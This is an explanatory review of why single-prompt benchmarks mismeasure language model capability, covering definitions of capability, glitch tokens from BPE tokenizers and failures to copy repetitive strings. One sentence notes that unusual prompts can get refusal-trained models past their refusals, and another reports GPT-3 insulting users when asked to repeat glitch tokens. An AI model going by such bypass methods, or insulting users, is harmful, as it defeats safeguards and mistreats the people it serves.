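# Why single-prompt tests give unreliable measures of language model capability

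## What a capability test measures, and what one prompt can show

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can fail to repeat a word when a prompt tells it to, but repeat the same word when the prompt shows it a few examples of words followed by their copies.

Capability testing aims to establish what language models can and cannot do. Its purposes include comparing models, tracking progress and estimating risks before a system goes into use (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the best-known benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-bench, give every model each task in a single wording. A score from such a test describes one model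 under one wording, but readers tend to take it as a fact about the model alone. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that moving from the score to a claim about capability is an inference that presupposes some theory of what being capable means.

### From text to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned list of numbers for each token (its embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers at every position, drawing on the positions before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's hidden states. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the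 logits rank the candidates for the next token.

A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Other rules draw at random, using probabilities that a formula called softmax computes from the logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable as it rises. Suppose YES has a logit of 2.0, NO has 1.5, and no other token comes close. Greedy decoding writes YES every time, while random drawing at a temperature of 1 writes it about 62% of the time. If a change of wording lowers the logit of YES by just 0.6, greedy decoding switches to writing NO every time, while random drawing still writes YES nearly half the time.

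The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. A short program, another model or a person then scores the answer.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. They treat the tokenizer, the decoding rule, and any content filters or hidden instructions that a company adds as background conditions. They compare the model to Kevin, an imaginary expert who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries and whose results depend partly on the lighting in the room. They concede that the boundary is largely a convention, but it is useful here because it shows how many of the things that affect a score lie outside the model.

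For the task of adding two-digit numbers, an item is a pair such as 23 and 34. A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which the tester inserts each item. "What is x + y?" and "Give the sum of x and y" are different templates for the same items. A benchmark with a thousand items and one template samples only one of the possible templates. Adding items would make the score more precise for that template but would not show how the model performs with another. Quirks of phrasing also may not cancel out across questions. As Jo and Wilson note, the same people or the same process usually produce all the phrasings in a benchmark, so a habit of style that happens to help or hurt a model's performance can affect the whole test.

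### Performance, capability and tendency

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished what someone does from what they are able to do. In the version Noam Chomsky made standard in 1965, performance is observable behaviour and competence is the knowledge behind it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt these terms to machines without assuming that machines know anything. They define performance as how well behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because they panicked.

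A model's capability is what it can do under some suitable conditions, whether or not a given test supplies them. A tendency, or propensity, is what a model is inclined to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical model in which more capability always raises the chance of success on an item, whereas a tendency helps only within a certain range, and too much or too little of it causes failure. One of the paper's items offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A very cautious model takes the certain 10 dollars and a reckless one chooses the 500, but neither mistake shows that the model is unable to calculate the averages. In experiments that shifted the tendencies of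 models from six families, capability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone.

A refusal is weak evidence that a model is unable to do a task. Developers train models on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this training changes how often a model attempts a task but not its chance of success when it does. Unusual prompts can often get the trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

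### Rival definitions of capability

"Suitable conditions" leaves a good deal open, and researchers have filled the gap in ways that call for quite different tests.

The definition behind most benchmarks, usually unstated, is that capability is the average score. Jo and Wilson trace it to classical test theory, a model of human testing from the early twentieth century that treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. If that were right for language models, a tester would need only enough questions. But wording, decoding settings and surrounding text shift a model's results systematically, so Jo and Wilson add terms for these shifts. With wording alone, the equation becomes:

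observed score = true score + shift due to wording + random error

A test with one wording per question cannot separate the first two terms on the right.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, treats capability as a hidden quantity that makes success more likely. It lets items differ in difficulty, so the tester needs to know how hard each one is. It can lead to a different conclusion than accuracy does from the same answers. Jo and Wilson compared the two approaches on seven open models and found one model that had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Cognitive diagnostic models instead break capability into separate skills. They give each item a "slip" probability, the chance of a wrong answer from someone who has every skill the item needs, and a "guess" probability, the chance of a right answer from someone who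 lacks at least one of them. The tester has to decide beforehand which skills each item requires, and a poor decision will distort the results.

Other definitions come from work on the models themselves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a set bound, so a tester has to sample many answers to the same question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of results across groups of items that share features such as task type and required output, so the tester has to vary those features on purpose. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, competence lies in the probabilities a model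 assigns to strings of text and performance lies in what it writes when prompted. A test of competence would then use those probabilities instead of the written answer, so the tester would need access to them.

Harding and Sharadin start from what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This definition correctly credits a student who can do the work but panics in a test. But suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding. A template that inserted the right answer into every prompt this way would make the model perfectly reliable, so the definition would count it as able to add.

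They therefore count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, or, loosely, cases where the model "tried". To check this, the tester changes the numbers, which should change the answer, and then changes something irrelevant, such as "+" to "plus", which should not. In the full procedure, the tester runs many items under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the check. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

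Of all these definitions, this one seems the most useful for interpreting a failed prompt, because it separates a model that attempts a task and gets it wrong from a model that is doing something else. But a model that adds correctly when it sees "+" and wrongly when it sees "plus" also fails the check for irrelevant changes. A strict tester would discard its answers as non-attempts, and the result would then omit the sensitivity to wording that one might want to measure. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant. And if training stopped a model from attempting some task under any prompt, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still count as having the ability under this definition.

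### Three questions, and two imaginary models

A tester may want to know whether a model can ever do a task, how often it does the task on ordinary prompts, or how badly it can do. These questions can have different answers for the same pair of models. Take two models and five templates that all ask for the same thing, with scores in percent:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Best | Average | Worst |
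|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 58 | 50 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Model A scores higher on its best prompt, but model B scores higher on average and on its worst prompt. A company that builds a product around one fixed template should choose A, because it can search for prompt 1. If its customers will write their own prompts, B is the better choice. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a dangerous task has reason to look at A's score of 90, even if few users would find the prompt that produces it. Harding and Sharadin observe that, for some harmful behaviour, a single situation in which it occurs may be cause for concern.

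A tester who picks one of the five prompts at random will find B ahead by 15 points four times out of five, and A ahead by 25 points the rest of the time. The averages differ by 7 points, which no single prompt shows.

Real results can be more lopsided than this. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models, now several generations old, on simple language tasks, with an average of about 240 templates per task. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place when each used its best template, scoring 0.74 out of 1. Their averages over all templates were 0.17 and 0.15. The task gives the model two words and asks which of them rhymes with a third, so guessing should score about 0.5. Averages that far below chance suggest that under most templates the models lost points mainly by failing to give either word in a form the scorer accepted, rather than by choosing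 the wrong word.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Saying that a model can do something means that it does it under some conditions. One genuine success is enough to prove such a claim, but disproving it requires ruling out every set of conditions. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability that would show on one template in five if present and never if absent. A single failure should lower the tester's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 44%. Ten failures on ten independently chosen templates should lower it to about 10%. Failures add up as evidence only if the conditions really vary, so ten templates that share the same flaw give little more evidence than one.

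A failure is even weaker evidence of a missing capability when something else could explain it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can infer a missing capability from a failure only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that capability. Its example is the trouble models have had counting the letters in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the model never receives the separate letters, and the error looks more like a problem with perceiving the letters than with counting them.

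Millière and Rathkopf sort explanations for models' failures by their source. Some failures come from demands that the test adds to the task. In one study, humans did better than models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or beat the humans. Other failures come from too little computation. When asked what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, an experimental model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. Failures can also come from interference. Small networks trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling their results on new problems.

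Luck is one explanation for success that doesn't require capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it will produce any answer. Luck is a more plausible explanation when the model gets many attempts or the answer is easy to guess, so a correct YES is almost no evidence of capability, but a correct ten-digit product is much stronger evidence. Picking the best of many templates also makes a high score by luck more likely. A model that guessed blindly between two words, on 100 items under each of 240 templates, could be expected to score roughly 0.64 on its luckiest template. The 0.74 in the rhyming task is clearly above that, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

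A model can also score well because the answers leaked into its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Even without a leak, a model can score well by using a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by answering yes when the two shared many words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote items on which this shortcut gave the wrong answer. Writing new items of that kind is the usual remedy for both problems.

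It is also hard to say which kinds of help from the prompt disqualify a success. The order to output 57 clearly does, because it contains the answer. A few-shot prompt, which places examples before the item, doesn't give away the answer if the examples use other items and other answers. Harding and Sharadin suggest that such examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of some other one, whereas a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a model copies a word only after seeing other words copied, the examples have shown it what to do, but it still has to produce the new word itself.

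## Why a model fails to repeat some single tokens

Repeating a word is about the simplest task a tester can set, and language models do it correctly for most common words. But their vocabularies also contain what researchers call glitch tokens, which a model replaces with something else when asked to repeat them. This is a separate problem from errors in copying long strings and from company filters that block certain outputs. Usually, the token was rare or absent in the model's training text. Such tokens exist because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text.

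### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, for instance, describes a BPE tokenizer with 201,088 tokens that extends GPT-4o's tokenizer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes BPE as starting with basic symbols, such as single characters, and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token.

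Suppose the tokenizer's training text contains the word "sun" six times, "run" four times and "zip" three times:

1. The pair u and n occurs ten times, more than any other, so the program adds the token "un".
2. The pair s and un occurs six times, so it adds "sun".
3. The pair r and un occurs four times, so it adds "run".
4. The pairs z and i, and i and p, tie at three. The program takes the earlier one and adds "zi".
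5. The pair zi and p occurs three times, so it adds "zip".

To split a new string, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, "unzip" goes from u-n-z-i-p to un-z-i-p, then to un-zi-p, and finally to un-zip. The model receives only the numbers for these two tokens, not their letters.

The same text could also reach a model as different tokens. The word "zip" could arrive as one token, as "zi" and "p", or as three separate letters, but the tokenizer always produces the first.

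The token "zi" stays in the vocabulary even though it occurs in this text only inside "zip". Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090 (the leading space is part of each token). The shorter string seems to have a token only because it was an intermediate step in building the longer one.

### Why some embeddings get little training

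Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). A string that is common in that dataset but rare in the model's training text gets a token that the model is hardly ever trained on. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suspected that the strings behind glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from online shops' internal pages, game logs and Reddit threads, which the developers may have left out of the models' training text. A reader of their post found several of the strings, including the best known, " SolidGoldMagikarp", in a list of usernames hosted on GitHub.

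A single document can be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, published its tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace the strangest tokens to their sources. Several came from one file that repeated dummy Latin text to show how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in one StarCoder2 model, and argues that tokenizer training fits large code repositories too closely.

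Comparing two models that share a tokenizer is a rough test of the mismatch explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of 993 candidate tokens as under-trained. OLMo v1.7 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 175 of 993. The models also differ in other ways, but size or design alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

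A token's embedding starts as random numbers. In models with separate input and output embeddings, training improves a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the input. If it never appears, the embedding stays close to its starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces the size of a model's parameters. Either way, the embedding that enters the first layer contains no information about the token's string.

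### Why the model also avoids writing these tokens

Training affects the output side differently. At every position in the training text, the training procedure raises the logit of the token that actually came next and lowers the others. With the standard training loss, the slope for token i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where L is the loss (the penalty that training reduces), z_i and p_i are the token's logit and probability, and y_i is 1 if the token is the correct one and 0 if not. For a token that is never correct, y_i is always 0 and the slope is always positive, so every training step pushes its logit down. The push weakens as the probability approaches zero, but nothing ever reverses it.

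The model computes a token's logit by multiplying its last hidden state by the token's output embedding, a second list of numbers used for writing. Land and Bartolo reason that all unused tokens undergo nearly the same updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions, and the model can give them all very low logits at once. A token whose logit is 15 below the highest has a probability of less than one in three million.

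A low logit alone doesn't stop a model from writing the string, because the model can spell it out in smaller tokens. A model that never writes "zip" as one token could still write "zi" and then "p". But this requires information about which string the prompt contained, which the untrained input embedding doesn't provide.

The two problems are harder to separate in models such as GPT-2, which use the same embeddings for input and output, so training that lowers a token's logit also changes its input embedding.

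### The first experiments

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in early 2023, while clustering the embeddings of older models. The same few strange strings kept appearing near the clusters' centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat the strings, using twelve wordings of a direct request, such as "Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?" The replies included claims not to have heard, unrelated words, other words spelled out letter by letter, and sometimes insults to the user.

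The twelve versions differ only in word order, politeness and quotation marks. For " Dragonbound", all twelve produced only the word "Deity", but because the versions are so similar, this is little more evidence than one failure would be.

A different kind of prompt led to a different result. The follow-up post, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, covers three models without instruction training: two sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Direct requests almost never got these models to repeat an anomalous token. The new prompt showed three strings, each followed by an arrow and a copy, and then the string to repeat, followed by an arrow. The numbers of correct copies were:

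| Model | Anomalous tokens (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT2-xl repeated half of the tokens when given a better prompt, so a tester who used only the direct request would have badly underestimated it. Even with the better prompt, all three models did far worse on these tokens than on anything else.

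The models copied the nonsense strings in the table about as well as English, even though these were random letters and digits that the models can't have learned as words. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't cause the failure. A random string normally splits into short, common tokens with well-trained embeddings, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token with a poorly trained embedding.

GPT-J copied every ordinary string but had the lowest score on the anomalous tokens. A reader suggested that its separate input and output embeddings might be the cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT2-small uses the same embeddings for both and scored almost as low.

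Rumbelow and Watkins also asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They then gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and found 374 problem tokens. They called 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", though they admitted that the definition was fuzzy. At least one of the two models could readily reproduce a "merely confused" token in some settings, but at least one had trouble when the token stood alone.

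Many of the 241 tokens are parts of words. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". The model must have got usable information from these tokens to complete the words correctly, so their embeddings had evidently received some training. This looks more like a tendency to finish words than an inability to copy. A single request marked right or wrong would put these answers in the same category as "distribute".

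### A stricter rule for confirming a glitch token

Land and Bartolo wanted a method that would work automatically on many models. They first removed tokens that can't go into a normal test prompt. Some of these tokens stand for only part of a character, and others are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from any text.

Next they look for suspicious embeddings. If a model has separate input embeddings, they measure the length of each one as a vector, since weight decay leaves unused tokens with embeddings close to zero. If a model has one shared list, they start from tokens that they know to be unused, average those tokens' embeddings, and compute how far each other token's embedding is from that average in direction:

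$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

Here E_i is the embedding of token i and u is the average embedding of the unused tokens. A value near 0 means the token looks unused.

Only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary then go through a behavioural test, which makes repetition as easy as possible. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input and shows the token copied many times. Another shows an assistant that begins its answer with the phrase the user asked about. A third simply repeats the token over and over. For each prompt, the model writes three tokens, and Land and Bartolo record the probability of the target token at each step. They keep the highest of all these values:

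$$P_{\max}(v) = \max_{k}\ \max_{t}\ p_{k,t}(v)$$

where v is the token, k the prompt and t the step. They confirm v as under-trained only if this maximum is below 1%.

A token passes if its probability reaches 1% on any one of the three prompts. For example, a token whose highest probabilities on the three prompts are 0.2%, 0.5% and 30% passes, even if the model would have written a different token every time. Because the test is this lenient, failing it is much stronger evidence that the model cannot repeat a token than failing a single direct request.

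The tradeoff is that the rule misses some faulty tokens, as Land and Bartolo acknowledge. It can also wrongly flag foreign words when a model tends to translate them into English, because the original word then gets a low probability even if its embedding is fine.

Testing only 2% of the vocabulary seems to miss few of the tokens a model fails to repeat. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, they confirmed 191 such tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only 2%. OLMo's training data is public, so they could also check whether the embeddings reflected how often each token occurred in that data. They found a strong correlation, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

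### Feeding in the same text as different tokens

If the embedding of one token causes the failure, a model should do better when the same text is encoded as different tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten open models in October 2026, using the test for glitch tokens from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In that test, the model must repeat each token in its vocabulary, spell it, and count its characters, with one prompt for each task and greedy decoding. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks.

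The first attempted fix was to delete the merge that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would leave the string in smaller pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens, but nearly 10% of the normal tokens started to fail, and the total number of failures rose. This happened because the tokenizer builds some normal tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure".

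Undoing a token's last merge may also produce another bad token. For example, undoing the last merge in " SolidGoldMagikarp" yields "GoldMagikarp", which is also on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of anomalous tokens.

GlitchPatch therefore leaves the tokenizer alone. For each glitch token, it searches for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text, tries up to eight of them on the model, and swaps the best one into the input, without changing the model's weights. Tang and colleagues chose and confirmed the replacements with one collection of prompts and scored them with another, so the result doesn't just reflect picking replacements that happened to pass the final test. On average, the replacements repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0% across models.

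Unusual tokenizations don't generally help. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested three models on the MMLU benchmark with the text split into single characters. Accuracy fell from 71.7% to 64.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 68.2% to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 59.5% to 30.4% for OLMo 2 7B, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models can read text in this form, but some are much less accurate when they do. Glitch tokens are an exception because models handle them even worse as single tokens than when they are split.

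For most of the repaired tokens, the model must already have been able to do the task, and the fault lay in how one token represented the text. The result also suggests that the main problem is on the input side. GlitchPatch doesn't change the output embeddings, so the glitch token's logit can remain as low as before. But the repetition test compares the text of the answer, not its tokens, so a model that has recognised the string can write it with shorter tokens. An older repair method, which blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens, supports this interpretation, as it repaired 58% on average in the same tests.

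The 85.1% average repair rate probably overstates how many failures came from a bad embedding. Smaller tokens make spelling and counting easier for any string, even one whose original token wasn't faulty. They help less with repetition, and the average repair rate for tokens that failed the repetition task was slightly lower, at 82.2%. Some of those tokens might also have passed with their original embedding if the prompt had included a few examples, as happened with GPT2-xl.

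This repair is impossible for 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B because they have no alternative spelling in normal tokens. Most of these are already single characters or bytes.

### Why one study counts 556 and another 22,026

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens, about 40 times as many, in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary size of 128,256 tokens.

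Part of the gap comes from the tasks. A quarter of the 22,026 failed only at counting characters, which is a different skill from copying. Tang and colleagues also give the numbers under narrower definitions:

| Model | What counts as a failure | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probability under 1% on all three repetitive prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat | 11,733 | 9.1% |
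| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat or to spell | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat, spell or count | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Even for repetition alone, the second study's count is 21 times as high. The models differ slightly, because Tang and colleagues used a later release, Llama 3.1 8B, in the version trained to follow instructions. They also tested the whole vocabulary, including tokens for incomplete characters, while Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 candidates. Testing the whole vocabulary added only 16 tokens for OLMo, so if Llama is similar, the limit on candidates explains little of the difference.

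The prompts and scoring rules probably explain most of these failures. Tang and colleagues gave the model only the instruction "Repeat the string:", followed by the token, and required the answer to match exactly. A model fails this test if it completes a word fragment instead of just repeating it, or, if the rule is applied strictly, if it drops a leading space. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop leading spaces even with normal tokens. Their test surrounded the token with copies of itself and passed it if the model gave it a probability of at least 1% even once.

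The two studies measure slightly different things. Land and Bartolo check the probability of one particular token, so a model that wrote the right string in smaller pieces could still fail. Tang and colleagues accept the right string whichever tokens the model uses to write it.

The 0.4% figure is the better estimate of the share of tokens that had almost no useful training. The 9.1% figure better reflects how often a plain request to repeat a token will fail, and it is not the share of the vocabulary that the model is unable to copy.

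### Glitch tokens in current models

Newer open models still fail the plain request on thousands of tokens. Tang and colleagues report 21,740 repetition failures in Gemma 4 31B (8.3% of its vocabulary), 16,884 in Qwen3.8-27B (6.8%) and 12,204 in GLM-4.7-Flash (7.9%). These counts use the same prompt and scoring rule, so they are easier to compare with one another than with Land and Bartolo's. Size seems to help only a little. Llama 3.1 70B fails on 10,049 tokens, compared with 11,733 for the 8B model, which has the same vocabulary.

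In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) reports that a similar one-line instruction also revealed anomalies in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

The evidence is thinner for the leading closed models, whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 and GPT-5. For Claude, they cite a post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which describes what happened when Claude was sent the words "see the below" and a dash, with nothing underneath. Claude often wrote the missing text itself, as if continuing the user's message, and if the prompt mentioned a maths proof, it wrote one. Some readers couldn't reproduce the effect, and others could only after changing the dash or the settings. The prompt contains only common words and the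 missing text causes the trouble, so the post isn't evidence of a glitch token in Opus 5. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which needn't involve a glitch token either.

When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that means "people". The two words are close in meaning, so the model had apparently learned something about the string, as ChatGPT had with "bsite". A prompt that first showed a few foreign words copied exactly would help to tell whether GPT-5 was unable to repeat the word or was translating it.

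## Why a model miscopies long or repetitive strings

A model that can copy each token in a string on its own may still miscopy the whole string. To copy a long string, it must also keep track of its position, and models do this badly when parts of the string look alike.

### Copying by position and copying by context

There are two natural ways to copy a string symbol by symbol. Copying by position means knowing that the next symbol is, say, the fourth, and looking up the fourth symbol of the original. Copying by context means finding where the last few copied symbols appear in the original and writing the symbol that follows them. People copying a page by hand usually do something like this with the last few words they wrote.

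Copying by context fails when the last few symbols occur in more than one place. Suppose a copier that looks only at the last two symbols has to copy 0110111:

| Written so far | Last two symbols | What comes after them in the original | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 1 (both times) | 1 |
| 011 | 11 | 0, 1 or the end | 0 |
| 0110 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 01101 | 01 | 1 (both times) | 1 |
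| 011011 | 11 | 0, 1 or the end | 1 |
| 0110111 | 11 | 0, 1 or the end | stop |

In the string 0110111, the pair 11 occurs three times. It is followed by 0 the first time, by 1 the second, and by the end of the string the third. Matching on the last two symbols therefore can't decide three of the six steps that follow a pair. Matching on three symbols also fails, because 011 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second. Copying by position gets every step right.

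Nearly all current language models are transformers, which move information between positions through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, several attention heads score every earlier position, turn the scores into weights with softmax, and add up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The scores depend on the tokens and, through a positional encoding, on how far apart they are.

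Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to copy by context. The first stores at each position the token that came just before it. The second, called an induction head, attends to positions where the stored token matches the one the model has just written, and raises the logits of the tokens at those positions. If a text mentions a "Ming vase" and the model later writes "Ming", the induction head raises the logit of "vase". Other heads can match longer contexts in the same way. Transformers learn to copy this way easily, and it works even on nonsense strings, as long as the contexts are distinctive.

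Copying by position is harder for a transformer than it sounds because the distance to the right symbol depends on the length of the string. If three marker tokens separate the original from the copy, the model has to attend 9 positions back to write the next symbol of a 7-symbol string, and 102 positions back for a 100-symbol string.

### Leading models on repetitive strings

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on three kinds of repetitive input, all well within the length the models accept:

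- Recursive strings start as one symbol and grow by joining two copies of the string with a random symbol between them. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010.
- Lopsided strings consist of the letters "a" and "b" in random order, with "a" making up about 95%.
- Number lists come from simulated physical signals that repeat every 2 to 10 values. The model has to rewrite each one as a Python list.

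The recursive and lopsided strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols, in five length ranges, and the lists had 200, 300, 400 or 500 numbers. Each length range and each list length had 50 inputs, and a copy counted as correct only if every symbol or number matched. For the two-symbol strings, Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model reads as single tokens, so unusual token splits can't explain the errors.

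Recursive strings are especially hard to copy by matching recent symbols against the original. In a recursive string of 4,095 symbols, the 2,047 symbols before the middle one are identical to the last 2,047, so a model would have to match more than 2,047 symbols to determine whether to write the middle symbol or stop.

All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. With 50 inputs per point, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the decline with length is much larger than this margin.

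These scores mostly reflect copying with little or no reasoning beforehand. Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low for Gemini, and don't report a setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. Their scoring may also have marked some correct copies of the lopsided strings as wrong, because the program kept every "a" and "b" in the response, including those in any opening such as "Here is an exact copy". The tests date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

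In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues held length constant and varied only the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters to make a string of 1,000 letters, then flipped each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. With a block of four letters, about 92% of the blocks stay intact at 2% flips and about 32% at 25% flips. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact, even though these more regular strings would be easier for a person to remember.

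Copying by context would explain this, since intact blocks provide many identical contexts. But a model might instead keep its place and "correct" a flipped letter to fit the pattern. The experiment scores whole strings, so it can't distinguish these two errors.

### What the proofs and small models explain

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models copy strings using a mix of two methods, one based on context and the other on position. They suggest that the context method fails on repetitive strings and that the position method works only for lengths like those in training. Their evidence comes from proofs about idealised models and experiments on small ones.

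A single-layer transformer provably cannot copy every string of up to five symbols from a two-symbol alphabet if its positional encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. Most leading models use an encoding of this kind, called RoPE. A simplified example shows the problem. With three markers between the original and the copy, the next symbol to copy is 7 positions back in a 5-symbol string but 6 back in a 4-symbol string. A single layer has no earlier layer to work out the string's length, and no fixed weighting of the two distances works for both strings.

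This doesn't explain the failures of leading models, which have many layers. Wen and colleagues also prove that two layers with RoPE are enough to copy all strings over a two-symbol alphabet, up to a length that grows with the permitted size of the model's parameters. One layer can use the markers to work out each token's position, and the next can use that position to find the matching symbol. The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution.

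Experiments suggest that models often don't learn to track positions when copying. Small transformers trained on random strings of up to 100 symbols, with every symbol equally likely, copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when some symbols were likelier than others. A model can usually copy the first kind of string by matching context, so that training didn't force the models to learn positions. Training on the second kind fixed the problem for strings of up to 100 symbols, but the models still failed on longer ones.

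Wen and colleagues then looked at the attention weights of a two-layer model as it miscopied a 100-symbol string. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which is useful for working out positions, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as in induction heads. In the second layer, the model attended to the right symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. On a string longer than any in training, the attention to the markers broke up partway through. This fits the conjecture, but attention maps don't show which weights caused the error, and a two-layer model may not work the way GPT-5.5 does.

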